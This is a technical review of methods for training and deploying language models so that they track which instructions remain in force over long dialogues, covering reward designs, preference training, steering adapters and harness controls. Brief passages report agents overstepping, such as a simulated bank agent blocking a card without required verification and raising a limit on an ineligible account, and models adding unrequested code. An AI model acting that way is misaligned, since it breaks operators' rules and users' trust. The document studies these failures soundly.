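OpenAI leaves the choice largely to developers, and trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. This reasoning works for topics, because a user who gets no answer can easily ask elsewhere. It would not justify loose permissions, because a mistake there can cost the user money. If the recipe app can also order groceries, answering the question about wine is part of its job, but it still needs the user's approval before it buys the four bottles.

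## Training models to track which instructions are in force

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each instruction that a reply satisfies. This does little to teach the model to drop an instruction once it has been withdrawn, because a reply that still obeys it can receive the full reward.

### Why ordinary rewards miss residue

For single requests, *ImpRIF* rewards an answer a with the share of the n constraints it satisfies:

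$$R(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a \models c_i)$$

The symbol after the sum is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint c_i and 0 if not. *SEIF* (2026), in which one model learns to write harder instructions while another learns to follow them, uses the same share of satisfied constraints. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, describes the multi-turn version of the skill as retaining layered instructions and following the system prompt throughout the dialogue.

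Suppose a user has withdrawn the rule requiring risk notes, and the rules still in force require English and a table. A reply in English with a table scores two out of two, and so does one that also includes a risk note. In GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that ImpRIF and several other methods use, the model writes a group of replies to the same request, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. These two replies get the same score, so training does not favor the one without the risk note.

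Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, has a formula for what happens next. Let π be the share of replies that show some behaviour, L the log-odds of that share, and g the number of standard deviations by which those replies outscore the others in their group. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. When g is zero, the behaviour stays as common as it was before reinforcement learning. Reflection AI used the formula to predict whether training would amplify or suppress misbehaviours such as needless formatting. It didn't apply it to residue, but under a reward that counts only live instructions, g for a harmless leftover should be close to zero.

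Beam's training includes conversations in which a simulated user sets a standing rule, a conditional rule, a rule for one turn, or a replacement for an earlier rule. A judge checks the final reply against the constraints active at that point, and the reply earns 1 if it satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise. This reward penalizes the model for following an old rule that conflicts with a newer one, such as replying in Chinese after the user has switched to English. It doesn't penalize the model for still following a rule that the user withdrew without replacing, or for keeping to a limit that the user has relaxed. It also doesn't penalize the model for applying a conditional rule when the condition isn't met, unless the list of active constraints explicitly rules that out.

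### How StateIF makes its data

Yang's training method, StateIF, puts the lapsed instructions into both the data and the reward. It builds on the state machine described earlier and generates dialogues as follows:

1. A language model writes a request with several compatible constraints, each with its own check. Code checks things like length and keywords, and another model grades things like tone on a five-level scale.
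2. A user agent picks one of 12 kinds of change or conflict and writes the next message. Two of the kinds involve no conflict and make up 40% of the quota, so that the trained model also sees many turns in which nothing should lapse. The agent often makes the wording harder, for example with nested negations.
3. An instruction agent updates the status of every instruction. A reviewer looks for errors, such as a temporary exception recorded as a withdrawal, and returns faulty updates.
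4. An assistant agent writes five candidate replies with their reasoning, and the best acceptable one goes into the data.

The assistant agent needs to know the correct status of each instruction, but the model trained to imitate its reasoning won't have that information. In an early version, Yang gave the agent the table of statuses, and the agent copied a status word from it in 35.4% of its reasoning traces. A model trained on those traces would have learned to consult a table it didn't have. Yang now gives the agent one plain sentence per instruction, such as a reminder that the user withdrew the risk notes at turn 5, and leaves out any labels that don't appear in the dialogue.

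Each dialogue has 30 turns, and every turn becomes a separate record. The simulation produced 17,800 records from roughly 600 dialogues, and the filters kept 12,900 of those records. Most of the rejected records were too long or mentioned an internal label.

### Which replies are good enough

To select replies, Yang uses the score described earlier, with its penalty of 0.2 times the share of lapsed constraints still followed. A reply that meets every live constraint but follows one of two lapsed ones falls short of the required 0.95:

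$$1 - 0.2 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.90$$

Because the penalty depends on the share of lapsed constraints a reply follows, the penalty for following each one shrinks as their number grows. A reply that follows one of five scores 0.96 and passes. With 18 lapsed constraints, a number Yang mentions, a reply could follow four and still pass with 0.956. Some replies that follow lapsed constraints have therefore probably entered the training data, although the procedure would choose a cleaner reply if one of the five candidates was otherwise equally good.

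Yang had practical reasons for this leniency. An earlier rule counted only the worst leftover in each reply, which left 70.9% of candidates tied. When no candidate was good, a much heavier penalty would favour replies that follow almost no instructions, old or new. The grading model also makes small mistakes, so a lapsed constraint counts as followed only if it scores at least 0.75. Without that cutoff, grading errors alone would reject 77.8% of the turns with 18 lapsed constraints.

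The score leaves out withdrawn prohibitions, such as the ban on the first person, because obeying them leaves nothing to observe. Yang has a language model pick them out. The reinforcement learning reward uses the same filtered list, so StateIF doesn't directly penalise a model for obeying a withdrawn prohibition. The user agent could test for this by lifting the ban on the first person and then asking for a personal letter. A reply without "I" would be good evidence of residue.

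### Writing down the state before answering

Training has two stages. In the first, called the cold start, the model learns by imitation to begin its reasoning with a list of the instructions and their current status. It then plans, answers and checks its answer. The list puts old instructions close to where the model is writing, so it doesn't have to work from a sentence 20 turns back. Earlier lists aren't kept in the history, so the model has to rebuild the list from the dialogue at each turn.

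The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The outcome reward depends only on the reply:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i} - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{j \in I'} w_j\,\mathbb{1}[v_j \ge 0.75]}{\sum_{j \in I'} w_j}$$

Here A is the set of live instructions, I′ is the filtered set of lapsed ones, and v is the result of each check. Ordinary rewards lack the second term, which makes the reply with the unwanted risk note score lower than the one without it. The weights w are larger for instructions that the latest message changed and for a rule that has just come back after an exception. The penalty is also larger for withdrawn rules.

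Three process rewards depend on the reasoning. One penalises repetition, and one penalises claims about instructions or changes that the dialogue doesn't support. The third compares the model's list with the reference list using the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct entries divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the reference has six entries and the model lists those six plus six wrong ones, it scores 12/18, or 0.67. A reward that only counted correct entries would give that list full marks and encourage the model to list everything. Yang gives the process rewards a smaller range than the outcome reward, so that a good list can't make up for a bad reply.

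### Results on Qwen3

Yang trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested them on five public benchmarks with nine metrics in total. All figures are in percentage points.

| | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 6.4 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Gain on multi-turn metrics | 6.5 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
| Gain on single-turn metrics | 6.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Fall over 30 SEQUOR turns, before training | 17.5 | 15.9 | 32.5 |
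| Fall over 30 SEQUOR turns, after training | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The models improved by 6 to 9 points even on the single-turn tests, where no instructions change. That part of the gain must come from something other than tracking changes in instructions, perhaps practice with requests that have many constraints. In the smallest model, the gains on the two kinds of test are almost equal.

The most striking result is that the decline over 30 turns nearly disappears. Yang attributes this to a better ability to keep satisfying the constraints "as the set is edited". But these curves come from the SEQUOR schedule in which, according to Canaverde and colleagues, the user gives three constraints at turn 1 and never changes them. The result is therefore good evidence that StateIF reduces omission, but it doesn't show whether the models notice when a constraint changes.

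None of the five benchmarks measures residue. SEQUOR scores only the live instructions. SysBench tests whether a model keeps to its system message over five turns. MultiChallenge tests retention, memory, version editing and consistency, and the other two use single requests. Yang defines residue and trains against it but doesn't report how often the trained models show it. Yang could have measured this by running the leftover check from the data selection on some unused dialogues.

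Language models wrote all the training dialogues and also decided which instructions were in force, so their misreadings became the reference answers. The state machine has no action for a rule that lapses because the subject has changed, so the trained models presumably got no practice with that. All three trained models belong to one family. Before training, the largest started above the two smaller ones on SEQUOR and ended below both, which left unusual room for improvement.

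### A comparison with ImpRIF

ImpRIF trains the same Qwen3 models, but on instructions whose conditions the model has to work out. One such instruction might be, "If the Berlin Wall fell in an odd year, write three paragraphs, otherwise two." The model has to recall that the Wall fell in 1989, check whether that year is odd, and then write three paragraphs. Because the instruction gives a length for each case, a model that gets the condition wrong writes the wrong number of paragraphs. ImpRIF represents these reasoning steps as a graph, turns the graph into worked reasoning for the model to imitate, and then rewards both correct answers and sound reasoning.

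Yang compares the two methods only at 32B. The ImpRIF paper also reports results for the smaller sizes, and its scores for the untrained models match Yang's, so the table extends the comparison to those sizes. It shows StateIF's lead in points, which is negative where ImpRIF did better.

| Benchmark | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench (unbroken run of correct turns) | −0.7 | +4.2 | +6.1 |
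| MultiChallenge | −6.0 | −5.1 | −6.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.5 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| FollowBench | +1.5 | +5.2 | +5.1 |

Yang attributes StateIF's loss to ImpRIF on MultiChallenge to the fact that constraints there are never withdrawn, much like ImpRIF's dialogues, where requirements accumulate. That can't be the whole explanation, because SysBench also tests whether a model keeps following earlier instructions, in this case a system message, and StateIF wins there at two of the three model sizes. One of StateIF's largest leads over ImpRIF is also on FollowBench, a single-turn test. The results therefore don't show simply that StateIF handles change and ImpRIF handles complexity.

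The ImpRIF paper also tests its two training stages separately. On SysBench, the 32B model scored 50.4% before either stage. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 57.6%, imitation of worked reasoning alone to 65.4%, and both to 69.2%. On MultiChallenge, reinforcement learning alone didn't help.

Yang does not report how much each part of StateIF contributes to its improvement. The improvement could come from the written list, the penalty for residue, or simply training on long dialogues with many constraints. To find out, one would train four versions on the same dialogues, with the list, the penalty, both, or neither.

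### Knowing that a rule has lapsed and still following it

Varshney and Yadav ran experiments of this kind and measured residue directly. Their method, StateWise, also teaches a model to write down which rules are in force and which have lapsed. The rules are about format, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase, so a program can check every reply and work out the correct list.

Asking for the list without training the model doesn't work. When an untrained Llama-3.1-8B was told to write the list before answering, it got the list right 0.3% of the time. It also followed fewer of the rules still in force, and more of the lapsed ones, than when it wasn't asked for a list.

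The researchers therefore trained the model in two supervised stages. It first learned to write the list and to answer from a correct one. It then generated its own examples, and the researchers kept only those with a correct list, no violation of a rule still in force, and no detectable trace of a lapsed rule. On familiar kinds of rule, the trained model wrote exactly the right list in 92% of turns. But it also followed lapsed rules about twice as often as the untrained model. For example, it could record that the user had withdrawn a request for bullet points and then use them anyway.

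Filtering alone evidently doesn't prevent this. The filter removes bad examples without teaching the model that they were bad. Varshney and Yadav suggest that training a model to obey rules better also makes it more likely to keep following rules that have been withdrawn. Training on single requests, with no lapsed rules, had a similar but milder effect. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training didn't raise residue but hardly reduced it.

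### Contrast pairs

The third stage of StateWise uses pairs of replies to the same dialogue. In most pairs, the rejected reply follows a lapsed rule and the preferred one doesn't. In the rest, the rejected reply breaks a live rule. The training method is direct preference optimization, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

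where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy. The function σ turns the bracket into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains on the rejected one. Whatever the two replies have in common largely cancels out, and what remains is the difference between following the lapsed rule and dropping it.

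This stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on test dialogues in which a third of the rule types were new to the model.

| Training | Live rules followed | Lapsed rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Single requests only | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Both supervised stages | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| The same, plus both kinds of pair | 83.4% | 9.4% |
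| The same, plus residue pairs only | 82.7% | 14.2% |
| The same, plus omission pairs only | 88.1% | 28.4% |
| The same, plus both kinds, half of them with the labels swapped | 84.9% | 24.2% |

Training only on pairs about rules still in force made residue worse, as ordinary training did. Training on both kinds of pair together worked best, perhaps because the model then sees that the same sort of rule should be followed in one dialogue and ignored in another. Swapping half of the labels removed the benefit of training on pairs, so extra practice on these dialogues can't explain it. The model's lists were about as accurate as before, but the pairs taught it to act on them.

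In the same experiments, Varshney and Yadav tested whether lists like StateIF's increase residue by naming withdrawn rules. As an earlier section described, a reminder that names these rules greatly increases residue in an untrained model. But a trained model whose list included them showed no more residue than one whose list left them out, so training seems to remove the danger of mentioning them.

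Reinforcement learning with a penalty, as in StateIF, could have the same effect as contrast pairs, but only if the model makes the mistake during training, whereas a contrast pair always contains it. If a model shows residue in 10% of its replies, 57% of groups of eight replies will include at least one case. At 1%, only 8% of groups will, and the rest contain nothing to penalise. Reflection AI dealt with a similar problem when it taught Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer, by sampling 16 replies to each question and discarding the questions on which every reply earned the same reward.

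StateWise reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction in IFEval, a standard test with single requests, from 72.5% to 66.0%. The model also did worse in conversations where rules only accumulate. Averaging its weights with those of the original model restored most of the lost ability, but residue went back up to 15.2%. The researchers didn't try the obvious remedy of mixing general instructions into the training. With a second random seed, the reduction in residue relative to the untrained model was too small to be certain. The experiments covered only formatting rules in scripted dialogues, and used models of a size that shows more residue than stronger models do.

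### A habit that spread from one kind of task

Reflection AI also needed counterexamples in a much larger training run. In some tasks, Beam played a customer service agent or personal assistant and had to ask a simulated user for necessary details the user had left out. After this training, it also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation.

The company kept the tasks and added two graders to the reward for ordinary conversations. One penalises unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalises withheld content, such as a request for clarification in place of an answer. The unnecessary questions became less common. The tasks had taught the model to ask questions, and the reward for conversations hadn't discouraged this before the graders were added. StateWise's supervised stages had the same gap, with many examples of following a rule but no penalty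 for following it at the wrong time.

### Steering every token

All these methods leave the instruction in the conversation and train the model to handle it better. *DIAL* (2026) can take the instruction out of the conversation. A small added network, called an adapter, reads the instruction separately and adjusts the model's activations at one layer for every token, so the instruction doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. A number α sets how strongly the instruction applies.

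To train the adapter, the researchers compute the probabilities of the next token with and without the instruction and combine them:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary prompted model. If the instruction makes "thy" 10 times more likely, α = 2 makes it 100 times more likely, before rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1. The adapter learns to reproduce these probabilities for values of α from 0.5 to 2, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

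The researchers tested how well an instruction persists in ten-turn conversations with Gemma-2-9B. The instruction was to include a theme, such as superhero stories, and judges rated the theme's presence from 0 to 2. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the rating fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10, about the same as with no instruction. With DIAL, which steered every token, the rating fell more slowly, from 1.55 to 1.13 and then 0.69 at the same turns.

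The researchers had trained the adapter only on single requests. They then trained another version, placing one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the requests. On a score that combines theme, relevance and fluency, this version stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. Training took about three times as long. The same change didn't help a variant that received the instruction only at the start of its first reply, and that variant scored 0.12 at turn 10. Training with earlier turns evidently helps only if the model keeps receiving the instruction.

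A much simpler way to keep the instruction reaching the model is to repeat it in every user message. With this repetition, the ordinary prompted model scored 1.34 at turn 10, about as well as the improved adapter. Repetition and DIAL together scored 1.47.

DIAL also suits some instructions better than others. At α = 2, the adapter alone satisfied 53.8% of IFEval prompts on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 72.8% for ordinary prompting. It satisfied only 4 of 31 instructions about which language to use, so the office agent's "Answer in French" would have to stay in the prompt.

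The researchers didn't test what happens when an instruction ends. Switching the adapter off would stop the steering at the next token, but the earlier replies would remain in the conversation and might keep the style going. The adapter also can't detect that an instruction has lapsed or that the current output is outside the instruction's scope. If left on, a pirate adapter would steer the contract and the text of the tool calls as well as the chat, so the harness would have to turn it off before each of those and back on for the message to the user.

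## Who should settle the scope: the model, the prompt or the software

Even a well-trained model sometimes misjudges which instructions apply, so developers and users have to decide how much to leave to its judgement. They can let the model infer an instruction's scope from what the writer evidently wants. They can state the scope in the prompt and rely on the model to take the words literally. Or they can have the software around the model work out which instructions apply and show the model only those.

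### Reading for intent

OpenAI leans towards letting the model infer the scope. Its 2025 Model Spec tells models to consider an instruction's "underlying intent and context" as well as its wording. When the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. To avoid asking trivial questions, it should assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

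This approach assumes that people say less than they mean and that a model can usually work out the rest. The first assumption is hard to dispute. The user who told the office agent to answer in French wasn't thinking about invitations, and listing every exception would have taken longer than doing the task. A model that reads for intent can also handle cases nobody foresaw.

A model may be able to infer an instruction's scope and still fail to do so. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, models put unsuitable saved preferences into formal letters, although an extra prompt showed that they could often identify the ones that didn't belong. Inference is also hard to predict. A prompt that works on a hundred test requests may fail on the next one because the model interprets the operator's purpose slightly differently.

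OpenAI limits how far a model may act on its guesses about what the user would like. A model can advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Firm wording also limits what the model may infer. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, give the example of a developer whose bot must answer with a single haiku, "no matter what". When a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, only a single haiku passes the test, even though many developers of haiku bots would be happy with three.

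### Taking the words literally

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a more literal model that "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", particularly at settings that make it think less. *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* has almost the same passage. Both guides advise writers to state the scope, for example with "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one."

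The main advantage of a model that reads instructions literally is predictability. An operator who runs one prompt on thousands of invoices can see where a rule fails, add a few words and expect the correction to work. Some evidence suggests that explicit limits help. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes a sample instruction to report unrelated bugs without fixing them and to commit only the tests the task calls for. Anthropic reports that this instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions and test code with no measurable change in task success, but gives no figures.

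Reading instructions literally works only if the writer knows in advance where a rule should apply. That is realistic for invoices, but a chat user may not know at turn 1 what they will want at turn 20.

It also reveals instructions whose wording never quite matched what the developer meant. Anthropic warns that developers who tell Opus 4.8 to "only report high-severity issues" in a code review may see it report fewer bugs than an earlier model, although it is better at finding them. It may investigate just as thoroughly, find the minor bugs and leave them out, as instructed. If a later step will filter the findings, the developer should ask for every bug at this stage. If not, Anthropic suggests replacing a word like "important" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause a test failure.

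The two companies are closer than these passages suggest. Anthropic is describing how particular models behave, and OpenAI says its GPT-5.5 reads prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". Anthropic also advises writers to give reasons, which help only if the model looks beyond the literal wording. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses.

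Giving the reason for a rule can widen or narrow its scope without the writer having to list the cases. If a model is told to avoid ellipses because its output will be read aloud, it can infer that it should also avoid arrows and emoji, and that an ellipsis is harmless in a file nobody will listen to. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving reasons for whole tasks too, by telling the model who the work is for and what it will enable them to do.

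### One table and five more sections

Suppose a user is looking at the first section of a report and writes, "Format this section as a table." Five more sections follow.

| Situation | Literal reading | Reading for intent |
|---|---|---|
| The first section is a budget and the others are ordinary prose. | The first section | The first section |
| All six sections describe suppliers in the same layout. | The first section | Possibly all six |
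| The same six sections, and the user adds, "because readers will compare prices." | The first section | Every section that lists prices |
| The user writes "every supplier section" instead of "this section". | All six | All six |

In the second case, the user may want all six sections to match, or may be trying out a table on one of them. The model should change the first section and offer to do the rest. A user who wanted all six can then ask for the others in one sentence, which is easier than noticing and undoing five unwanted changes. OpenAI's rule against overstepping also supports this approach.

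In an automated pipeline, nobody is there to accept the offer, so the operator should write "every supplier section" or give the reason, then check the result on a report that also contains a prose section.

### Letting software choose what the model sees

The argument for letting software settle the scope is that a model can't misapply an instruction it never receives. Software can reliably decide which instructions to show the model when the scope depends on something it can detect, such as a click on an "Approve" button, a deadline, or the current folder, as with directory-level instruction files. A developer can test such a rule without running a model. The objection is that many limits depend on what people mean, which ordinary software can't detect.

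Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how developers can change a model's instructions during a session. The harness adds a system message to the end of the conversation, and the message applies from there on. It has the operator's authority and takes precedence over earlier system messages that conflict with it. The old instruction stays in the input, as with permission changes in Codex.

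A developer can make a system message turn-scoped by setting its `clear_at` field to `next_user_message`. The model then receives the text only until the next user message arrives, though the message stays in the stored conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks for a status update and the harness adds that the reader is on call, so the reply should have fewer than 50 words. The model no longer receives that limit when the user makes the next request, so it can't mistake it for a standing instruction.

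However, these messages can expire too early. The API through which the harness calls the model counts tool results as user messages. If the model looks something up before writing the status update, the result removes the word limit before the model starts writing. To prevent this, the harness has to add the message again after each tool result. The limit also disappears if the user replies, "Mention the rollback too," even though the user is still working on the same update. Yang's one-turn exception has the same problem.

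The harness can also add or withdraw tools during a conversation. For the office agent, it could withhold the email tool until the user clicks to approve the list of recipients, and withdraw it once the invitations have gone out. The agent could still draft emails without the tool. This is much safer than relying on the model to follow the rule, provided the agent has no other way to send email. But if the user types "The list looks good, I'll just check it with Maria" instead of clicking, something has to decide whether that counts as approval, and a program that looks for words like "good" would wrongly decide that it does.

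A model may not follow an instruction delivered this way. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, because their training leads them to treat instructions there as suspect. Claude models also resist system messages that seem to work against the user, so Anthropic advises developers to state what has changed and avoid phrases like "ignore what the user said".

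### A mode that grants standing consent

Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* shows how a harness can switch on and off a model's permission to use a tool that divides a job among parallel agents. The sample program allows up to 200 subtasks per call, so using the tool can be expensive. Normally the model may use it only when the user asks. While the mode is on, the model has standing consent to use it for every substantial task.

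The tool's description contains both rules from the start and never changes. Short system messages tell the model which rule applies. If the user switches the mode off while the agent is working on turn 14, the session goes like this:

| Point in the session | What the harness adds | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | A notice that the mode is on, with a pointer to the tool's description | Use the tool without asking |
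| Turn 11 | A one-line reminder that the mode is still on | Use the tool without asking |
| Turn 14, after the user switches the mode off | Nothing yet | Use the tool without asking, as far as it can tell |
| Turn 15 | A notice that the mode is off | Use the tool only if the user asks for it |

The delay at turn 14 occurs because the program sends the notice with the user's next message. The API also accepts system messages after tool results, so the program could send the notice sooner. It could also block the tool until the model has received the notice.

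After turn 15, the model's context still contains the consent clause and the earlier notices, so the model has to treat the newest notice as current. Removing the tool would prevent mistakes, but then the user couldn't ask for it either. The sample program also runs the tool whenever the model calls it, without checking whether the mode is on. The software therefore gives the model the current condition but relies on the model to obey it.

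Anthropic's demonstration doesn't test whether the model stops using the tool. After switching the mode off, Anthropic asks for a brief summary and adds "no fan-out needed", which rules out the tool anyway. A better test would follow the exit notice with a large task that doesn't mention the tool, and count how often the model uses it. Anthropic also gives no evidence that a reminder every ten turns helps.

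### Instructions loaded on demand

Skill files let the model choose which instructions to load. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes presenting skills in up to three levels of detail. The agent first sees only a skill's name and a short description, then when the skill applies, and finally the full guide with procedures and examples. This keeps irrelevant guides out of the input, but the agent can miss a skill it needs if the description is poor.

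*Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compares loading skills on demand with loading them all at once. Loading on demand used up to 81.7% fewer tokens but often took longer, because the model needed an extra call to choose the skills. With Qwen3-8B and a library of about 50 skills, the average time rose from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds. The agent chose the right skills more often on average when loading on demand, but neither method was consistently better.

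The agent can also look up the rules itself. In *PolicyBank* (2026), an agent that called a tool to retrieve policies did only slightly worse than the baseline, though the paper warns that weaker models may underuse the available policies. According to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), developers widely adopted on-demand loading based on engineering intuition, before anyone had measured it.

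These studies mostly concern whether an agent finds the right instructions, and they don't show whether it stops following them when the task changes. Unless the harness removes a loaded skill, its full text stays in the conversation, and the model can still apply it to the next task.

Software can also choose rules by looking for triggers in a request, but people word the same request in different ways. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) tested policies for an agent that handles recruitment data. One policy listed what the system could do and required the agent to decline everything else. It helped with at least five tasks that the agent failed in all three attempts without policies and passed in all three with the full set. But the researchers needed another policy for requests whose wording didn't trigger the first one.

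### Separate agents and finishing touches

A harness can also give each task to a separate agent with its own input. If the agent that writes contracts never receives the pirate persona, the persona can't affect the contract. In Anthropic's orchestration program, each subagent gets a short system prompt and a description of its subtask, but not the earlier conversation. It also can't pass the job on, because it doesn't get the tool for starting more agents.

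This protects the subagent from irrelevant instructions but also cuts it off from relevant ones. The agent writing the contract still needs the ban on quoting internal prices, so somebody has to include it in the agent's input. When the main agent writes the subtask, it chooses which rules to pass on, and a mistake there affects the whole subtask. Anthropic recommends subagents for independent work and advises against them when the agent has to keep track of context across steps.

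Software can apply some rules without the model. If every email from a company must end with the same legal notice, the mail program can add it after the model has finished, so the model can't omit it, however long the conversation. McMillan required a comment in every new function, and agents often left it out. A script that ran afterwards could have added it every time.

Software can remove text as well. Anthropic suggests stripping out an occasional unwanted opening such as "Here is the requested summary". But the text has to be the same every time, and the program has to recognise reliably where it belongs. A program can identify an email, but it can't always determine whether "we could meet you halfway" refers to a price and needs a risk note. The operator should also tell the model what the software adds, or the email may end with two legal notices.

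### Does filtering improve compliance?

Few experiments directly compare a filtered set of instructions with the full set. Eliav's results suggest that filtering should help, since models followed each rule less reliably as the number of rules grew. But all those rules applied to the essay, and irrelevant rules might interfere less than relevant ones.

The closest comparison is Varshney and Yadav's reminder experiment, in which residue was far lower when the reminder listed only the rules still in force than when it also named the withdrawn ones. They made both lists from a perfect record of the conversation, which a real harness wouldn't have. The earlier messages also stayed in the context, so the experiment tested filtering the reminder but not the history.

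*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) shows how much depends on choosing the right rule. The researchers trained small models to classify cases from the records of tool-using agents. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.283 out of 1 when it read the raw record of about 2,100 tokens, and 0.603 when it read a summary of about 185 tokens that included the applicable rule. Adding the rule to the raw record helped nearly as much, so most of the gain came from the rule rather than from removing other text. Supplying the wrong rule was worse than supplying none. In the main comparison, the researchers gave the model the correct rule, so the gain shows what a perfect filter could achieve.

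Other work filters the conversation history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that keeping only the latest exchange, or replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, often preserved the quality of its answers with about an eighth of the text. In the real conversations studied, 36.4% of user messages made sense on their own. But a harness that kept only the latest exchange would lose the office agent's instruction to answer in French as soon as the conversation moved on. Average quality could still stay high if few conversations contained such instructions. Replacing only the model's replies with summaries is safer because it keeps the user's words.

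### Restating the rules and asking the model to check

The easiest remedies change only the prompt. Reminders reduced omission in several of the studies described earlier, and DIAL found that repeating an instruction in every user message kept it effective for ten turns. But a reminder can identify lapsed instructions only if its writer already knows which ones have lapsed, and an out-of-date reminder reinforces the wrong rule.

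*One Battle After Another* (2025) tested a related remedy, a system prompt that explains what the task requires. Removing this prompt lowered robustness scores by about 9 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but raised Llama-4's score by about 2 points. The prompt helped the stronger models most and may have distracted the weakest.

Another option is to ask the model to work out the scope before it acts. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* with agents serving customers of a simulated bank. They saved conversations at points where the agent was about to act and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 continue from there. In some runs, they added an instruction to "identify the user's currently authorized goal", the requirements that applied and any missing evidence, then take the smallest lawful next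 step.

The instruction left the pattern of violations "largely intact". In one case, a customer reported a stolen card, and the bank's rules required the agent to verify certain details before blocking it permanently. Gemini blocked the card without verifying them in all six runs, three with the instruction and three without. The other two models didn't break the rule in their first step, but they didn't finish protecting the card either.

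This is weak evidence that such instructions don't work. The researchers tried the instruction at only four saved points, with three runs per model and a single step in each run. Gemini broke the rules most often and Fable 5 least often with or without the instruction, but that could also be true if the instruction had reduced every model's violations. The published totals combine runs with and without the instruction, so they don't show whether it reduced violations.

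The stolen card case suggests why a general check might fail. A model that doesn't realise a requirement applies may leave it out when asked to list the requirements. A check at the first step can also miss a later mistake. In another case, without the checking instruction, Gemini correctly raised the cash withdrawal limit on an eligible account and then raised it on an ineligible one.

A separate verifier might judge whether an agent stayed within scope better than the agent itself. Anthropic says verifiers with a fresh context tend to outperform self-critique, though it gives no figures. The verifier would need the original instructions as well as the result to tell whether the agent had stayed within their scope.

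### When nobody announces the change

Suppose the office agent's user clicks to approve the twelve recipients, and the harness makes the email tool available. Before the agent sends anything, the user writes, "Tom's team has dropped out of the project, so we'll need a smaller room." Three of the twelve people work for Tom. The user hasn't withdrawn the approval, so the harness has no event to react to. A model that read the message literally would book a smaller room and still send all twelve invitations.

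Only a reader that considers why the user approved the list is likely to notice the problem and ask whether Tom's team should still come. The model may still miss it, just as the best model in Chao and colleagues' tests often missed unannounced changes.

A harness could combine the two approaches by having the model list the current instructions, as StateIF trains models to do, and hiding the rest. The harness should keep every original instruction and have the model rebuild the list from them at each turn. Otherwise, if the model wrongly marked an instruction as lapsed, it would no longer have the text it needed to correct the mistake.

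For permissions, the harness can also let the model suspend an approval whenever something seems to have changed, but require a click from the user to restore it. If the model is too cautious about Tom's team, the user has to click once more. This limits the harm from wrongly assuming consent, but it can't make the model notice that the user's plans have changed, so the invitations still go out if the model misses the remark.
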